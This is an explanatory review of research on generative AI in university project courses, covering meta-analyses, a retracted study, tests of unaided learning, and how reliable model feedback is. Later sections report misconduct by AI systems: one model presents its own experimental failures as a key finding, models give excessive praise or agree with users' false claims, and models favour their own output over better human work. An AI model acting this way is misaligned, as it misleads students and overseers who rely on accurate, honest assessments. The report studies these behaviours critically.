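A study with 20 students per group needs an observed effect of about 0.63 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, and one with 200 per group needs about 0.20. If the true effect is 0.2, the smaller study can reach significance only by overestimating it at least threefold. If journals publish only significant results, the published small studies will all report large effects. Small studies may also have larger true effects, since a teacher can give 20 students closer help with using a model than 200. Fan and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias in the studies they reviewed.

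Hu and colleagues also found an average effect of 0.98 on tests written by researchers, compared with 0.56 on standardised tests. A test written for one experiment tends to cover exactly what the lessons with the model covered. This overlap is especially likely in project courses, because a teacher usually writes the rubric for a particular project and there is no standardised test for a task such as designing a kettle.

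#### How far the averages disagree

Other meta-analyses report quite different average effects. Han, Peng and Liu (2025), in *The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes*, found an average of 0.45, with larger effects in schools and in short experiments. Two conference papers from April 2026 report higher averages. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI* reports 0.69, with larger effects in universities and in courses of ten weeks or more, the reverse of what Han and colleagues found. *Generative AI in Education*, which covers only academic performance such as test scores and grades, reports 1.19.

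| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average effect | Where effects were larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 68 | 0.45 | Schools, short experiments, small samples |
| Fan and colleagues | 36 | 0.50 | Collaborative learning |
| Hu and colleagues | 21 | 0.57 | Small samples, researchers' own tests |
| *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI* | 56 | 0.69 | Universities, ten weeks or more |

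The averages also depend on what the comparison group received. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) pooled 41 studies comparing AI feedback with feedback from people, which is the relevant comparison for a teacher who already comments on every draft. The average difference was 0.25 in favour of AI and was not significant. AI feedback could have an effect of 0.5 compared with no help and an effect near zero compared with a good teacher.

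### A retracted average

The best-known figure comes from Wang and Fan, who reported in May 2025 that ChatGPT improved learning performance by *g* = 0.87 across 51 studies. The journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), the editor had lost confidence in the analysis because of discrepancies, and Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 500 times before the retraction, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Wang and Fan also gave a separate estimate for project-based learning, which readers may still see in later work and should disregard.

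Critics had objected well before the retraction. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* lists mistakes in copying data from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and faulty analysis. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed the same 51 studies and found that correcting for publication bias greatly reduced the effects and removed the evidence of a benefit.

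The list of studies had problems too. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) found that it included one article twice, one that a journal had already retracted, one without a comparison group and one that was itself a meta-analysis. Of the 51 articles, 31 also appeared in an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which had found an average effect of 0.70. The two meta-analyses could not confirm each other because they drew largely on the same experiments.

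### Whether the model was the only difference

Lawson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the original experiments were fair tests of ChatGPT. If a class that solves problems with ChatGPT's help learns more than a class that has no help, the cause could be ChatGPT or simply having help. For each experiment, Lawson and colleagues asked whether both groups had the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the final test and the same time to learn. They did not count features specific to ChatGPT, such as replies to a student's own questions, as unfair differences.

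They examined 63 comparisons from the studies Deng and colleagues had pooled. Both groups clearly had the same kind of teaching in 11 and clearly different kinds in 19, and in 18 of those 19 the difference in teaching favoured the ChatGPT group. For the other 33, the articles described the teaching too vaguely to tell. Only six comparisons clearly passed all three checks. If every unclear answer counts as a pass, the number rises to 43, so missing descriptions are at least as big a problem as unfair comparisons.

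Of the 48 experiments that tested or graded students' work, seven let the ChatGPT group use ChatGPT in the final test, so they did not measure learning. In one of the seven, students with ChatGPT translated a text while the others translated it without any software. Of the remaining 41 comparisons, 27 found that the ChatGPT group did better, but only one of those clearly passed all three checks.

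The coding required judgement, and two coders working separately agreed on about 83 per cent of their decisions before discussing the rest. Poor controls also affected the comparisons that found no difference, and none of those nine clearly passed all three checks. The review therefore shows that these experiments cannot establish the size of any benefit from ChatGPT, not that there is none.

The product-design study has some of the same weaknesses. Class time was equal, but the class with AI was also taught to check and revise AI output and had a simulated reviewer to rehearse with. Its students also used the tools to make their final projects, which is much like taking the translation test with ChatGPT.

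### From an average to one course

Even a perfectly run meta-analysis gives an average over many courses, and the effect in one teacher's course may differ from it. Researchers can estimate how much the effect varies, and that estimate is more useful to a teacher than the average. Tuomi, an education researcher quoted by 404 Media, therefore goes a little too far in considering Deng and colleagues' average meaningless on the grounds that the studies behind it are so varied.

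Han and colleagues report that 95 per cent of the variation among their results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The narrow interval around their average effect, from 0.43 to 0.47, shows only how precisely they estimated that average, and the effect in a new course could be far outside it.

A prediction interval estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall. It adds the variance of the true effects between studies, *τ*², to the uncertainty in the average, *SE*²:

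average ± *t* × √(*τ*² + *SE*²)

Fan and colleagues' results vary less than Han and colleagues' do. Using their published figures gives

0.50 ± 2.03 × √(0.07 + 0.064²) = 0.50 ± 0.55

or roughly −0.05 to 1.05. A new course like the ones they pooled could therefore see no benefit or a very large one. A four-week project might not be much like them, since about half of the 132 results come from courses with individually adapted teaching (34) or with traditional, teacher-led lessons (33). 

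The pooled studies are also getting old. Fan and colleagues stopped searching in July 2025 and could compare only two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The effect was 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for GPT-4, and the difference was not significant. Better models will probably improve students' projects, but we can't assume from these figures that students will learn proportionally more.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different students in the same class. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes two randomised trials in high-school physics, neither of which involved projects. In the first, 121 students had to spend five weeks using a system that recommended work to them. Low-achieving students who received AI-written hints improved their scores (*d* = 0.67), while high-achieving students became worse at managing their own learning (*d* = −0.48), which an average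 of test scores would not show.

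## What students can do afterwards without the model

Students may produce a better project without learning more, since a model may have supplied the best parts. Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, define performance as what someone does during a task, with whatever help they have at the time, and learning as a lasting change that lets them keep a skill and use it elsewhere on their own. A student who crams the night before a test can perform well in the morning and remember little a month later. Yan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI assistant improved the comments undergraduates wrote on one another's work, but the improvement shrank once the researchers took the assistant away.

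In programming courses, the quality of the code students submit can be almost unrelated to how well they can explain it. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a course in which an AI examiner questioned each student for 16 minutes about their submitted code. Students' scores in this examination were unrelated to the quality of their code but correlated with their performance across their degree.

Unaided transfer, meaning later performance on a new task without the model, would show learning. Three weeks after the final presentation, each member of the kettle team might get a desk lamp, short descriptions of three people who use it, and an hour to write a list of requirements. The product has to be new because a student could remember the kettle's requirements without being able to write any others. Each student works alone because one member may have written the team's whole list. The scores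 need to be compared with those of students who did the same project without a model, because four weeks of designing would teach most people something.

None of the project-course studies described so far tested what students could do afterwards without the model, so the best evidence comes from shorter tasks. One comparison of real projects found large changes in the product but did not measure learning.

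### Two years of software projects

Kataoka, Li and Matsuno (2026), in *Amplifiers or Equalizers?*, compared two years of the same third-year software engineering course. After ten weeks of lectures, each student spent five weeks building an application of their own choice. The content and instructors stayed the same, but the 48 students in 2024 mostly used the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, while the 46 students in 2025 mostly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model.

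The course instructor measured each program in COSMIC function points, which count the movements of data between a program, its users and its storage. A program that lets someone type in a booking and then saves it has two points. The count reflects how much a program does but doesn't measure its quality.

| Size of programs, in function points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.56 | 30.13 |
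| Median | 8.00 | 29.50 |
| Standard deviation | 7.06 | 17.16 |
| Gap between largest and smallest | 36 | 65 |

The average program more than tripled in size. Whether the gap between students grew depends on how one measures it. In points, it clearly did, since the standard deviation rose from about 7 to about 17. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which measures the spread relative to the typical program:

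2024: 7.06 ÷ 9.56 = 0.74

2025: 17.16 ÷ 30.13 = 0.57

By this measure the gap narrowed. In 2024, the program of a student one standard deviation above the mean would have had 16.6 points, nearly seven times the size of the 2.5-point program of a student one standard deviation below it. In 2025, the two programs would have had 47.3 and 13.0 points. The difference grew from 14 points to 34, but the larger program would have been less than four times the size of the smaller.

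The standard deviation would have stayed at 7.06 if the newer model had added the same number of points to every program's score, and would have risen to about 22 if it had multiplied every score by the same factor. The actual standard deviation is between the two.

Kataoka and colleagues conclude that better models are both equalisers, because weak programmers can now build ambitious applications, and amplifiers, because stronger students pull further ahead. The correlations only partly support this. Programming skill correlated moderately with reliability, measured as the share of 24 tests each program passed (*r* = 0.39, about 15 per cent of the variation), but barely with program size (*r* = 0.16, under 3 per cent of the variation, not significant). The students who built the largest programs were therefore mostly not the best programmers. Kataoka and colleagues suspect that these students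 were better at breaking problems down and directing a model, but did not measure this, and the students may instead have worked longer or chosen bigger applications.

The correlations also seem to combine both years. Kataoka and colleagues report a second, rank-based correlation of 0.33 between skill and reliability, with *p* < 0.01, but a correlation of that size would not reach *p* < 0.01 with only 46 or 48 students. If the years are combined, the correlations cannot show that skill mattered less for size once the better model arrived.

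The two groups of students were a year apart, so they could differ for reasons other than the model, including a year's extra practice with chatbots. The more serious problem is that program size doesn't measure learning. Kataoka and colleagues tested programming skill before and after the course, on a six-level scale, but do not report whether it rose more in one year than in the other. They argue, plausibly, that larger programs give students a reason to practise skills such as software architecture, which a tiny program doesn't need. But a student whose model designed the architecture may have practised very little of it.

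### Four kinds of feedback and a later test

Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, did include a later test without AI, in an experiment much larger than any on projects. The 1,176 students analysed were taking compulsory first-year biology, chemistry or physics at four universities. Ates randomly assigned their 48 course sections to four kinds of feedback:

- **Peer feedback.** Two classmates commented on each draft, using a template based on the rubric.
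- **Direct AI feedback.** A tool built on GPT-5 commented on the draft as soon as the student handed it in.
- **Reflective AI feedback.** The student first judged the draft against the rubric, then received the tool's comments.
- **Hybrid feedback.** The student judged the draft, received comments from two classmates and then from the tool, and wrote a memo of 100 to 150 words explaining which suggestions they had accepted, changed or rejected.

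The tool pointed out strengths, missing evidence and unsupported claims, but could not rewrite the text. In each of three rounds over six weeks, students drafted a scientific argument of a few hundred words, received feedback and revised it. Markers scored the claim, evidence, reasoning and treatment of limitations from 1 to 4 each, for a total between 4 and 16.

In week 10, about two weeks after the last round, the students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without the tool or the internet. This fits the definition of unaided transfer, though they had practised this kind of task three times. They had also taken a test of scientific concepts the week before.

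The table gives the differences between groups as effect sizes (Cohen's *d*). An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Improvement from draft to revision | Concept test | Later task without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI against peer | 0.25 | 0.08* | −0.12* |
| Reflective AI against peer | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Hybrid against peer | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
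| Reflective AI against direct AI | 0.29 | 0.17* | 0.39 |
| Hybrid against direct AI | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid against reflective AI | 0.11* | 0.07* | 0.09* |

Students with direct AI feedback improved their drafts more than students with peer feedback, but scored slightly lower on the later task, at 11.46 points against 11.82. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence of harm, but it does show that an advantage in revision need not carry over to work done alone. The reflective and hybrid groups scored higher, at 12.61 and 12.88. One of the paper's tables labels their leads over the direct AI group, 1.15 and 1.42, as standardised, but these are points on the 16-point scale. The effect sizes are 0.39 and 0.48.

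Ates also measured feedback uptake, combining students' explanations of their revisions, how well the revisions matched the feedback, the time spent reading the feedback and the share of substantial changes that came from it. Uptake was about the same for direct AI and peer feedback, and higher in the reflective and hybrid groups. Part of this difference may come from the measure itself, because coders also counted a revision as matching if it followed from the student's own self-evaluation, and only the reflective and hybrid groups wrote one.

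The better designs required students to put more work into the same argument by judging their own drafts, comparing several sets of comments and justifying their choices, and Ates did not equalise the time. The AI groups also received training in using the tool, which the peer group did not. Training cannot explain the difference between reflective and direct feedback, since both groups had it, but the extra effort could. A teacher may not mind, because feedback is largely meant to get students to think harder about their drafts. Still, the experiment can't show that self-evaluation is a better use of that time than, say, writing a fourth argument.

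Scientific argumentation also differs from project work. Each student wrote a short text alone, and the same four criteria applied every time. A kettle team makes one large product over a month, and what each member practises depends on how the team divides the work. Still, the result suggests that project courses could easily have each student mark the draft against the rubric before anyone reads the model's comments. Ates considers the reflective design the better default for large classes because it did nearly as well as the hybrid one and took much less organising.

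Delaying the model's help can lead students to learn less. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* reports a randomised experiment in which 199 US college students worked through 13 tasks on a principle of multimedia teaching. Half received the correct answer with an explanation after their first attempt. The others first got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer only if they continued to struggle. The students who got hints first found the feedback more encouraging and put in more mental effort, but learned significantly less. Some of the difference in learning was associated with students submitting three or more answers to a task, which can be a sign of guessing.

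The two experiments are compatible. Ates's students formed a judgement and then got the comments in full, whereas students in the other experiment had to wait for information they needed. Most tasks in that other experiment also had a right answer that could be withheld.

### When gains in practice disappear

The clearest case of gains that did not last comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. This is the randomised study of chatbots that Pisan cites.

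In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor's instructions also included a correct solution to each problem and the mistakes teachers expected pupils to make.

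An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the scores as fractions of full marks:

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Average with books and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +0.137 (48 per cent higher) | −0.054 (17 per cent lower) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +0.361 (127 per cent higher) | −0.004 (no significant difference) |

Because the average scores were low, the percentages make the effects look larger than they do in marks. The loss from GPT Base was about five marks out of 100, or 0.19 standard deviations (0.054 ÷ 0.277). GPT Tutor avoided this loss but produced no gain in the exam, even though its users had more than doubled their practice scores.

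GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes, but that would probably not remove the harm. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that pupils did worse in the exam when GPT-4 had tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. They attribute the harm mainly to pupils using the chatbot as a crutch. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and a more accurate model makes asking that more tempting.

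Pupils did not notice the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Asking students in a course evaluation how much a model helped them would not have revealed either result.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment measured unaided performance but not what pupils remembered weeks later. Kumar and colleagues' test of unaided creativity has the same limit. GPT Tutor relied on correct solutions, which an open-ended project does not have.

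#### Later studies that agree

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants did better while they had AI, but without it they did worse and were more likely to give up. Persistence matters in projects because most problems take more than one attempt.

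*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Its main finding is that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The study is observational, comparing problems and settings where AI was easier to use with those where it was harder, but it covers nearly three years of ordinary study, which no trial has done.

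#### A study that found gains

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A random half of the groups could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without help.

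The students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21). Their second essays were also 0.24 standard deviations better. The results after a week fall just short of the usual threshold for significance, at *p* = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essay. The gain on the first test may be inflated because students with AI broke the test's rules more often. Excluding those who admitted doing so reduces that gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

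Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that tested learners without help after they had used AI. The average gain was 0.19 (interval 0.08 to 0.29), which is positive but less than half the averages in the broader meta-analyses. Bastani and colleagues' result is therefore a warning about one way of using a model, not the typical outcome.

How students used ChatGPT may explain the difference. Contractor and Reyes read the conversations and found that 61 per cent of users had it explain things or otherwise worked with it, 9 per cent had it do the work, and the rest did both. Students who had it do the work handed in first essays rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, while the essays they wrote unaided a week later were rated 0.14 below. But this group was only about six students, and they had chosen to work that way.

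Contractor and Reyes summarise six experiments that provide stronger evidence. Each gave all participants the same AI tool and randomly varied how they were steered to use it. In four, learners did better on later tests if, for example, the tool withheld answers or they had to take notes, with gains from 0.13 to 0.78. The other two found no benefit.

The Middlebury result also shouldn't be applied directly to a project course because everyone in the study had the same fixed time. Those with AI spent more of that time reading and searching and less writing, whereas students working on a project at home can use a model to finish early. Contractor and Reyes say their findings do not imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

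### Stronger and weaker students

Bastani and colleagues found that both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores during practice, with the weakest pupils gaining most. In the exam, the spread was no narrower than among pupils who had never had a chatbot. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the gap was closing. The narrower relative gap in Kataoka and colleagues' course may also be limited to work done with a model, since they measured programs that students built with a model's help.

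Ates found that students who started out less able to use feedback lost more from direct AI feedback, compared with the reflective and hybrid designs. These students may have found it harder to tell which of the tool's comments deserved attention, and a self-evaluation would have helped them do so. The finding could be a false positive, because Ates did not plan this analysis in advance and tested at least six such combinations.

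*Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes a graduate course on time series analysis in which two groups of students each had AI for one of two midterm exams. Access to AI was associated with better scores only among students who were adequately prepared. This seems to contradict Bastani and colleagues' practice results, in which the weakest students gained the most.

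One possible explanation is that weak students gain most when the model can do the whole task, and strong students when someone has to judge its answer. Anyone on the kettle team can get a presentable list of requirements from a model, but only a student who already knows what a testable requirement looks like will see that "easy to pour" isn't testable and shouldn't be on the list.

### Working with models as a skill to teach

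Many teachers would object that tests without AI measure the wrong thing. In their view, designers and programmers now work with models every day, so a course that bans models trains students for a job that no longer exists. Kataoka and colleagues make a similar argument and want software courses to teach students how to collaborate with models.

Some courses already check whether students understand the code they write with AI. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes a visualisation course, taught entirely through projects, that showed students how to use AI coding tools and had them explain their code aloud in regular lab sessions. The instructors thought that the teaching improved the projects and that the questions improved understanding, but the course had no exams to check these impressions. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory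 programming course that let students use AI and had teaching assistants interview them about their code every week. Students still showed adequate understanding in written exams, which suggests that a course can allow AI and still teach the basics. However, students also studied the material before class, so the result cannot be credited to either the interviews or the preparation alone.

To support the objection, a study would have to show that teaching students to work with models makes them better at it. A good project made during the course is not enough, for the same reason as before. The study would have to give students a new task later, this time with a model, and compare them with students who had the same model but not the teaching.

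The study should also have the model do the task alone, to show how much students add. In an invented example, the model alone scores 70 out of 100 on the desk lamp task, students using it without the teaching score 74, and students using it with the teaching score 82. The untaught students add 4 points and the taught students add 12. Students who scored 70 would have added nothing, even if their lists looked polished. Planting a mistake in the model's draft, such as a safety standard that doesn't exist, would show whether students check what they receive.

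Even if the teaching worked, students might still need to be able to do the job themselves. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she worries people who use these tools as a crutch will not build the skills they need to use them well. The paper compares this to flying, where the US aviation regulator advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could cope when it failed. The graduate exam results are consistent with this concern, as is the link between programming skill and reliability in Kataoka and colleagues' course. Researchers could test it by measuring what students can do alone at the start and checking whether this predicts how much they later add to a model's work. A strong link would mean that a project course has to teach students to do the work alone, even if its only aim is to prepare them to work with AI.

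The later test should also use a model that the students have not practised with. In Kataoka and colleagues' study, the students' programs tripled in size although the lectures stayed the same, probably because the students had switched to a better model. A skill that depends on how one model behaves could be out of date before the students graduate.

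## How reliable the feedback is

An experienced user can catch some of a model's mistakes, but students who want comments on a draft are usually still learning what a good draft looks like. They depend on the comments being right, and comments can go wrong in more ways than by stating something false. These invented examples come from the kettle project:

| Failure | What happens to the kettle team |
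|---|---|
| False statement | The model writes that the report never gives the weight of the full kettle, but page 3 gives it as 2.6 kg. |
| Generic comment | "Consider your users' needs in more depth" would fit any project in the class. |
| Wrong priority | Four comments concern the layout of the requirements table, and none mentions that the table sets no weight limit. |
| Unmerited praise | The model calls the user research "thorough" when the team interviewed three flatmates. |
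| Different verdict on the same draft | The model finds the case for a tap convincing on Monday and weak on Tuesday, though nobody has changed the file. |
| Comment that depends on the student | One member mentions that English is her second language, and the model corrects her grammar instead of questioning her argument. |

The team can catch the false statement by checking its own report. It would have to submit the draft twice to discover the changed verdict, and it will never see the comments a different student would have received on the same draft.

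### Why projects are harder than exercises

Giving a model the correct solution does not remove all mistakes from its feedback. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined GPT-4's comments on statistics exams, cites earlier research that found substantial errors in feedback from models that had the correct solutions. A project such as designing a kettle has no single correct solution to give the model. A kettle with a tap at the base and one with a second handle could both be good designs, so a comment can be bad advice without contradicting any answer key.

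The model's feedback is also based only on how a team presents its prototype. If the report says a prototype kettle pours smoothly, the model can't fill it with water and check. A photograph shows the kettle's shape, but not its weight or whether the spout drips. A team that builds well but writes badly may therefore get worse comments than it deserves, and a team that builds badly but writes well may get better ones.

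A language model has no information about what a team tried last week unless someone provides it. It may suggest a tipping stand to a team that has already dropped one because it scalded a volunteer.

### False statements

Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise a study in which two experienced instructors checked a model's explanations of logical errors in beginners' programs. Of 30 explanations, 28 identified at least one real error, but only 10 were completely correct. The instructors also marked down explanations that left something out, so not all of the other 20 were false. Thirty explanations are too few to estimate an error rate, and a program is easier to check than a design report.

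A model can also make mistakes about the assignment itself. *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* (Yu, 2025) synthesises 33 research reviews from 2022 to 2025, most of them about universities and ChatGPT. The reviews describe models that misread a student's answer, apply criteria that do not exist, or refer to structures that are not in the work. A kettle team might lose an afternoon writing a marketing plan because a model's feedback wrongly listed it as a rubric requirement. The synthesis identifies recurring problems but does not measure how often they occur, and the models it covers are now old.

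Without a reliable rate, a teacher can still work out what an assumed one would mean. If a share *e* of comments is wrong, and mistakes are independent of one another, then

chance of at least one wrong comment among *n* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With 5 per cent of comments wrong and ten comments on a draft, this gives

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40

| Assumed share of wrong comments | At least one in a set of ten | At least one over four milestones (40 comments) |
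|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, about 60 of the course's 1,200 comments would be wrong. About 12 of the 30 teams would get at least one wrong comment at each milestone, and about 26 would have had at least one by the end of the project. Mistakes probably cluster, since a model that misreads a draft may get several comments wrong for the same reason. In that case fewer teams would be affected, but each of them would get more bad advice. Asking for three comments instead of ten would cut the chance of a draft getting a wrong comment from 40 to 14 per cent, and students are more likely to read three.

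*Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research in which feedback that called a wrong answer correct was particularly harmful, because students found this error harder to detect. If a team's report gives the kettle's weight and the model wrongly says it is missing, the team will probably notice. But if the model approves a capacity the team miscalculated, the team has no reason to check it again.

Students' ratings are a poor guide to the accuracy of feedback. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback*, Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025) had GPT-4o comment on physics students' written explanations of how they solved a quiz problem. Fewer than half of the 730 students chose the right answer on the harder of two quizzes. Most students called the comments "mostly accurate", and those who got the problem wrong rated them no differently from those who got it right. Allen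 and colleagues consider this extremely promising, but they had not yet compared the comments with a human marker's, so the ratings show only that students trusted the comments.

### Seven models on 35 projects

The broadest comparison of models on project work is *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026), from the University of Trento in Italy. It used projects by 142 trainee secondary teachers, who had worked in 35 groups for two and a half hours to redesign a lesson that had failed. Seven models received each project with the teachers' rubric and were asked to assess it impartially, justify their marks with references to the project, and suggest improvements. The models were the versions available in September 2024 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced.

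Agostini and Picasso then had GPT-4o check the feedback for nine elements, grouped as praise, critique, advice and requests for clarification. An element scored one point for each project whose feedback contained it.

| Element | Lowest of the seven models (out of 35) | Highest of the seven models (out of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise: general | 35 | 35 |
| Praise: recognising progress | 12 | 20 |
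| Critique: correcting errors | 0 | 5 |
| Critique: content | 5 | 30 |
| Critique: approach | 26 | 35 |
| Advice: specific to the project | 30 | 35 |
| Advice: general, on the project | 28 | 32 |
| Advice: for future work | 15 | 27 |
| Request for clarification | 5 | 12 |

Every model praised every project, although the instructions did not call for praise. Nearly all the feedback contained advice, which the instructions did call for. Requests for clarification, which leave the most thinking to students, were much rarer. One of the better ones, from Gemini, was about how the group planned to integrate student feedback into the assessment phase.

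Error corrections were the least common element, and GPT-4o and Mixtral made none. The study does not report how many errors the projects contained, so it is unclear whether this is a problem. It also scored only whether an element was present, so a mistaken criticism earned the same point as a sound one.

The scoring looks unreliable. The paper uses the same sentence, about improving the structure of a classroom debate, to illustrate both critique of content and critique of approach. It counts a suggestion to make a learning objective more measurable as correcting an error. Leaving aside scores of 0 and 35, 25 of the remaining 47 scores are multiples of five, where chance would produce about eight, so GPT-4o may have estimated some totals instead of counting. The study also did not score the teachers' own feedback, so it is unclear whether 35 out of 35 for praise is unusual.

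Agostini and Picasso conclude that models can write well-structured feedback when given clear context and instructions. Their results support the claim about structure, but they don't show that a group would have been right to follow the advice.

### Generic comments and wrong priorities

Some of the advice in the Trento study could have applied to almost any group. Llama 3.1 recommended integrating digital technologies "to support learning and enhance the student experience", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also suggested digital tools. Neither suggestion is false, so a check for factual errors would not flag them. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work that found models relied on fixed response patterns and adapted little, especially on loosely defined problems.

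The reviews in Yu's synthesis often called model feedback "personalised" but rarely explained what it was adapted to. Often the word meant only that the feedback was immediate. Yu also reports that ChatGPT tended to comment on everything, while trained raters picked out what mattered most, and that so many comments can overwhelm students who know little about the subject. For example, the kettle team might work through nine small corrections and never reach the more important comment about weight.

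Choosing priorities is still difficult for much newer models. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work and marked the results against the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra gave one experiment too small a budget, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model reviewing the kettle project might similarly treat a broken thermometer as evidence that the design overheats.

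The closest thing to a test of how well models judge projects is TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton that measures whether models can pick the AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers prefer. Over 92 pairs of proposals, experienced researchers were right about 77 per cent of the time. Leading models ranged from 41 per cent, no better than guessing, to 60 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which newer versions have since replaced. Student projects are simpler than research proposals, so models may do better on them. Still, the result is a reason to trust a model's judgement that a requirement is untestable more than its judgement of which of two concepts is more promising.

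### Praise, agreement and a model's own work

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as distinct behaviours. Sycophantic agreement means echoing a user's claim that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. To measure it, the researchers first ask a neutral question to confirm that the model can answer correctly, then check whether it changes its answer when the user asserts something else.

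A teacher could apply this method to the facts in a project. A model that correctly gives the weight of 1.7 litres of water as 1.7 kg should not accept a team's figure of 1.2 kg. The method does not work for questions with no established answer, such as whether a tap is better than a spout, so agreement is hardest to measure on the design decisions where a team most needs someone to disagree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) calls for tests designed specifically for AI tutors.

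Praise is also hard to measure, because whether it is excessive depends on what the model is praising, how good the work is and what could be expected of the person. By that standard, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that excessive praise was common in modern models, especially in areas that involve interpreting social situations. A report on how people with arthritis feel about their kitchens may be closer to those areas than a wiring diagram is. The praise that all seven models gave in Trento could have been deserved, since even a weak project usually has something good in it. Praise becomes a problem when a team takes it to mean they can stop revising.

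Yu argues that better instructions will not reliably fix this, citing evidence that models often give answers that please users over answers that are true, even after extra training. Telling a model to list only weaknesses would remove the compliments, but it would not make the model better at telling strong work from weak, and it might lead the model to invent faults in a good draft.

A model may also favour a draft it helped to write. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated Epoch AI's exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, and models preferred their own output to better human work. Unlike most of the studies here, this one tested current models, but its tasks came from a research organisation, not from students. A kettle team that has ChatGPT draft its requirements and then review them may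 get a more favourable review than a team that wrote its own.

A model's preference for its own work is hard to interpret when nobody can say objectively which work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) raises this problem with earlier research on open-ended tasks, where a strong model might rate its own answers highly because they are good, so it used questions with verifiable answers. Poor judgement could also look like favouritism, since a model that can't recognise weak answers will sometimes choose its own, as it would anyone else's. The preference is not universal. In Trento, GPT-4o scored its own feedback lowest of the seven, at 179 points out of 315.

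### Different verdicts on the same draft

A model usually picks each word at random from several candidates, with likelier words coming up more often. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much chance matters. If the model gives candidate *i* a score *z*ᵢ, then

probability of candidate *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*) over all candidates *j*

Suppose the model has written "The case for the tap is" and the next word can only be "convincing", with a score of 2, or "weak", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "convincing" 73 per cent of the time and "weak" 27 per cent. Two runs on the same draft would give different words 39 per cent of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). At a temperature of 0.2, it writes "convincing" more than 99 per cent of the time, and two runs differ in about one case in 75.

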